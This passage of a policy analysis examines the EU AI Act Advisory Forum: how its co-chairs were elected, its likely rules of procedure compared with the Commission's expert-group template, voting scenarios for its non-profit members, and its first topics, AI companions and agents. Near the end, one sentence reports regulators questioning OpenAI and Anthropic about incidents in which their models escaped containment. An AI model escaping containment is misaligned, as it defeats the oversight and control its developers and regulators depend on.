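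In July ECNL asked how the Forum would vote and who would sit in its working groups. It also asked whether the Forum would become "another lobbying avenue for AI businesses" and whether the Commission would treat consultation as box-ticking. Good rules can help limit lobbying, but they can do much less to prevent box-ticking, because the Commission is free to ignore even a balanced Forum.

ECNL had also sent the Commission recommendations for the rules on behalf of a group of human rights organisations and public interest researchers, but it does not seem to have published them. Article 67 leaves the rules to the Forum itself, but ECNL presumably expected Commission officials to write the first draft. In an ordinary expert group, the responsible Commission department proposes the rules and the members adopt them.

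### The election of the co-chairs

The second meeting took place in Brussels and online. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera to represent the Forum's non-commercial views and Catarina Santos Nunes to represent its commercial ones. Lázaro Cabrera is deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) Europe, where she leads work on protecting fundamental rights as the EU implements its technology laws. Santos Nunes is chief operating officer and chief compliance officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells an AI platform for predictive analytics.

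CDT Europe, which provides one of the Forum's two co-chairs, had publicly criticised how the AI Office set up the Forum by signing the April letter about the delay, which Statewatch reproduces. Starkdata is a less obvious choice for the commercial side, since Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also have seats. The balance rule also covers the co-chairs, but two people cannot represent all three of non-commercial interests, SMEs and larger firms. Choosing a commercial co-chair from outside the largest AI developers was probably the best option available.

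The Commission has not said how many candidates stood, how many votes they received or who could vote for whom. Who could vote for whom matters most. If each side chose its own co-chair, NGOs and academics elected Lázaro Cabrera. If all members voted for both posts, companies and their associations helped choose the non-commercial side's co-chair, and could in future back a candidate less likely to oppose them. Either way, a rights advocate won a post that could have gone to an academic, so the NGOs either found allies or faced little competition.

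The arrangement gives non-commercial members half of the leadership, whatever their share of the seats. How much influence this gives them depends on the chairs' powers. Under the Commission's standard rules for expert groups, the chair is responsible for the agenda and minutes and can call a meeting with the department's agreement. If the Forum's co-chairs must exercise such powers jointly, either side can keep an item off the draft agenda, which the NGOs could not do by voting.

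The co-chairs will serve for two years, until November 2028, but the members' two-year terms should end around June 2028 if they are counted from when the members were appointed. Since the co-chairs must be members, the Forum will need an early election unless the Commission renews both of their memberships.

### The rules of procedure

Members adopted the rules at the same meeting. The Commission describes them as a clear framework for the Forum's work and decision-making, but neither its account nor Uuk's summary of the meeting gives any of the rules. The closest guides to their contents are the Commission's template and two sets of rules based on it.

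The Forum probably started from the template in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Decision of 30.5.2016 establishing horizontal rules* (2016). In a reply published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission groups advisory bodies created by EU legislation with its own expert groups where they have a similar role. The European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024), which the Act also created, cited the template when it adopted its first rules. So did the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, the Forum's smaller predecessor, which also mixed companies, academics and civil society.

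| Subject | European Commission template | High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence | European Artificial Intelligence Board, 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Consensus if possible, otherwise a simple majority of members | Same | Same |
| Dissent | Members who voted against or abstained may have their reasons annexed | Same | Statements before the vote; no right to an annex in the voting rules |
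| Agenda | Secretariat drafts it under the chair's responsibility; members adopt it | Same | AI Office drafts it with the chair; three member states can request an item |
| Sub-groups | Commission sets them up and defines their task | Two working groups, with chairs chosen by the Commission | Board sets them up; AI Office chairs them |
| Conflicts of interest | Members appointed in a personal capacity must report changes | Same | Outside experts and observers must declare interests, except public authorities |
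| Publication | Agendas, minutes and submissions | Same, but discussions are confidential by default | Agendas, participants and minutes, with redactions where needed |

The Forum cannot have copied the template's rule on sub-groups word for word, because Article 67 lets the Forum set them up itself. That power does not settle who joins or leads them. The High-Level Expert Group had a useful safeguard. Each working group's final work had to be adopted by the whole group, which could comment on it first. A similar rule would give an NGO that missed the drafting a chance to object, though the text is harder to change by then.

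Short deadlines would weaken that safeguard. The template requires the secretariat to send documents at least 14 days before a meeting, or five in urgent cases. The High-Level Expert Group and the Board both cut the normal period to seven days. A company's regulatory team can read a draft opinion in that time, but it may be too short for a network such as ERGO to consult Roma organisations in several countries and give a considered reply.

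The High-Level Expert Group's rules also let the Commission replace a member who missed two meetings in a row with someone from the reserve list. This is sensible for a working body, but a similar rule could change the Forum's balance, because the members with the fewest staff are the most likely to miss meetings. If the Forum has one, the Commission would need to replace an absent NGO with another NGO to preserve the balance.

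The template's conflict-of-interest rules would cover few Forum members, because they apply only to people appointed in a personal capacity, who must act independently and declare their interests. A professor with an individual seat might therefore have to disclose an industry grant, while an employee representing Microsoft would not have to declare anything. The lack of a declaration matters less for Microsoft's representative, whose interest is obvious, than for an association's representative, whose employer may be less well known than the association.

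The template would help outsiders most through its rules on publication. The Register of expert groups must show the interest that each member organisation represents. On the standard application form, organisations choose from a list that has separate entries for industry, SMEs, civil society and academia, and defines industry as companies too large to be SMEs. The form also separates NGOs from business associations. If the Commission used this form for the Forum, it already has most of the data needed to check the balance rule. However, an organisation may tick more than one interest, so some associations could appear as both industry and SMEs.

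### What 36 votes could do

The following examples illustrate what ECNL's 36 non-profit members could achieve under different voting rules. They do not describe the rules the Forum adopted. They also assume that all 36 vote together, which is generous, since some may be business associations.

The Act calls the five permanent bodies members, so this calculation assumes that all 179 members have a vote. A simple majority of the members is then 90, and an opinion fails if fewer than 90 vote for it. The 36 hold 20 percent of the votes and cannot block an opinion alone. They would need 54 others to vote against, abstain or be absent.

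Attendance therefore matters a good deal. If only 125 members took part, including all 36 non-profits, the other 89 could not pass anything without them. The template sets no quorum, but requiring a majority of all members has much the same effect. If the Forum counts only the votes cast, the non-profits lose this advantage. With 125 votes cast, they would need 27 other members to vote with them to block a proposal.

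Written votes could be worse for small organisations. The AI Board's 2024 rules treat a failure to reply as agreement, and the deadline can be as short as five working days. That is reasonable for 27 governments with officials assigned to the work. If the Forum adopted the same rule, members who didn't reply would be counted as voting in favour, and the 36 would have to persuade 54 others to reply rather than just to stay away.

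The permanent members have only five seats but could decide a close vote. If the 174 appointed members split evenly, each side would have 87 votes and need three more to win. The three standards bodies have three votes between them, so they could decide what the Forum advises on a standardisation request addressed to themselves.

Under strict consensus, any one of the 36 could block an opinion, but so could Google or the carmakers' association. The NGOs could therefore never get the Forum to recommend something that a single company firmly opposed. Strict consensus among 179 members would probably produce very little advice, or advice too vague to be useful.

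The template uses a weaker form of consensus, in which members try to agree and vote if they cannot. A minority therefore has influence only as long as the majority would rather negotiate than outvote it. The majority has a reason to negotiate, because an opinion that all sides support carries more weight with the Commission than one that passed by 90 votes to 89. The minority will have the least influence on the subjects that companies care about most.

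The right to annex a dissent is probably more useful to the NGOs than any blocking power they could realistically have. Under the template, the 36 could attach their reasons to any opinion they voted against, and nothing suggests that a smaller group could not. The Forum's opinions have an effect only if they persuade the officials who read them, and a well-argued annex can also persuade them. However, the headline would still be the Forum's recommendation, and many readers will read no further.

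This right applies only after a vote, so members who let the chair declare a consensus would lose it. The template also provides for "a document" summarising the dissenters' reasons, which could mean one for all of them or one for each. A shared document would be hard to agree on if, for example, an NGO rejected an opinion as too weak and a manufacturer rejected it as too strict.

### The first topics

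At the November meeting, the AI Office presented possible areas of work on which it wants the Forum's advice. Members then split into groups to discuss either AI companions (chatbots that people use for company or emotional support) or AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). They also discussed the Forum's future work, and the groups reported back to the full meeting.

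Both topics suit a mixed membership. Developers know how they build a companion and what they can change, while consumer and disability groups are more likely to hear from people harmed by one. Balance is harder to achieve on agents, because several companies on the Forum sell them and will have detailed views on any rule that affects them. The format also favoured interests with more than one seat. The European AI Forum and its member associations could send people to both discussions, but ERGO's single representative had to choose.

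The AI Office chose the two topics, but members could suggest others during the discussion of future work. They could also try to persuade the AI Board to request an opinion. The Board's chair, Jean Carberry, came to the November meeting to explain its work, as did the chair and vice-chair of the Scientific Panel, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës.

Two days later Lázaro Cabrera, the non-commercial co-chair, presented the Forum to the member states' representatives on the Board, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The report names no one else from the Forum, so Lázaro Cabrera seems to have presented alone. At the same meeting the Board endorsed new rules under which it will elect its chair for two years. That should spare the Forum's co-chairs from having to get to know a new counterpart every six months. The Board's 2024 rules allowed joint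 meetings and joint documents with other advisory groups, though the AI Office decided when to hold the meetings.

The Scientific Panel has moved faster than the Forum. By its meeting of 23 November, it had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The comparison is a little unfair because the Forum is almost three times as large and has a much wider remit. The Forum also could not sensibly have done this job, since both companies are Forum members and would have been helping to write the questions put to them.

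A better test of how the Commission uses the Forum is the template for fundamental rights impact assessments, which some organisations will have to complete before they use high-risk AI systems. The Forum includes both rights groups and companies that would have to fill in the template. Uuk reports that the AI Office developed the draft with input from FRA, but mentions no request to the Forum as a whole. The Commission has opened the draft to public comment until 15 January 2027, so Forum members can respond like anyone else.

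By early December 2026 the Forum does not appear to have issued an opinion on this template or on any other subject.
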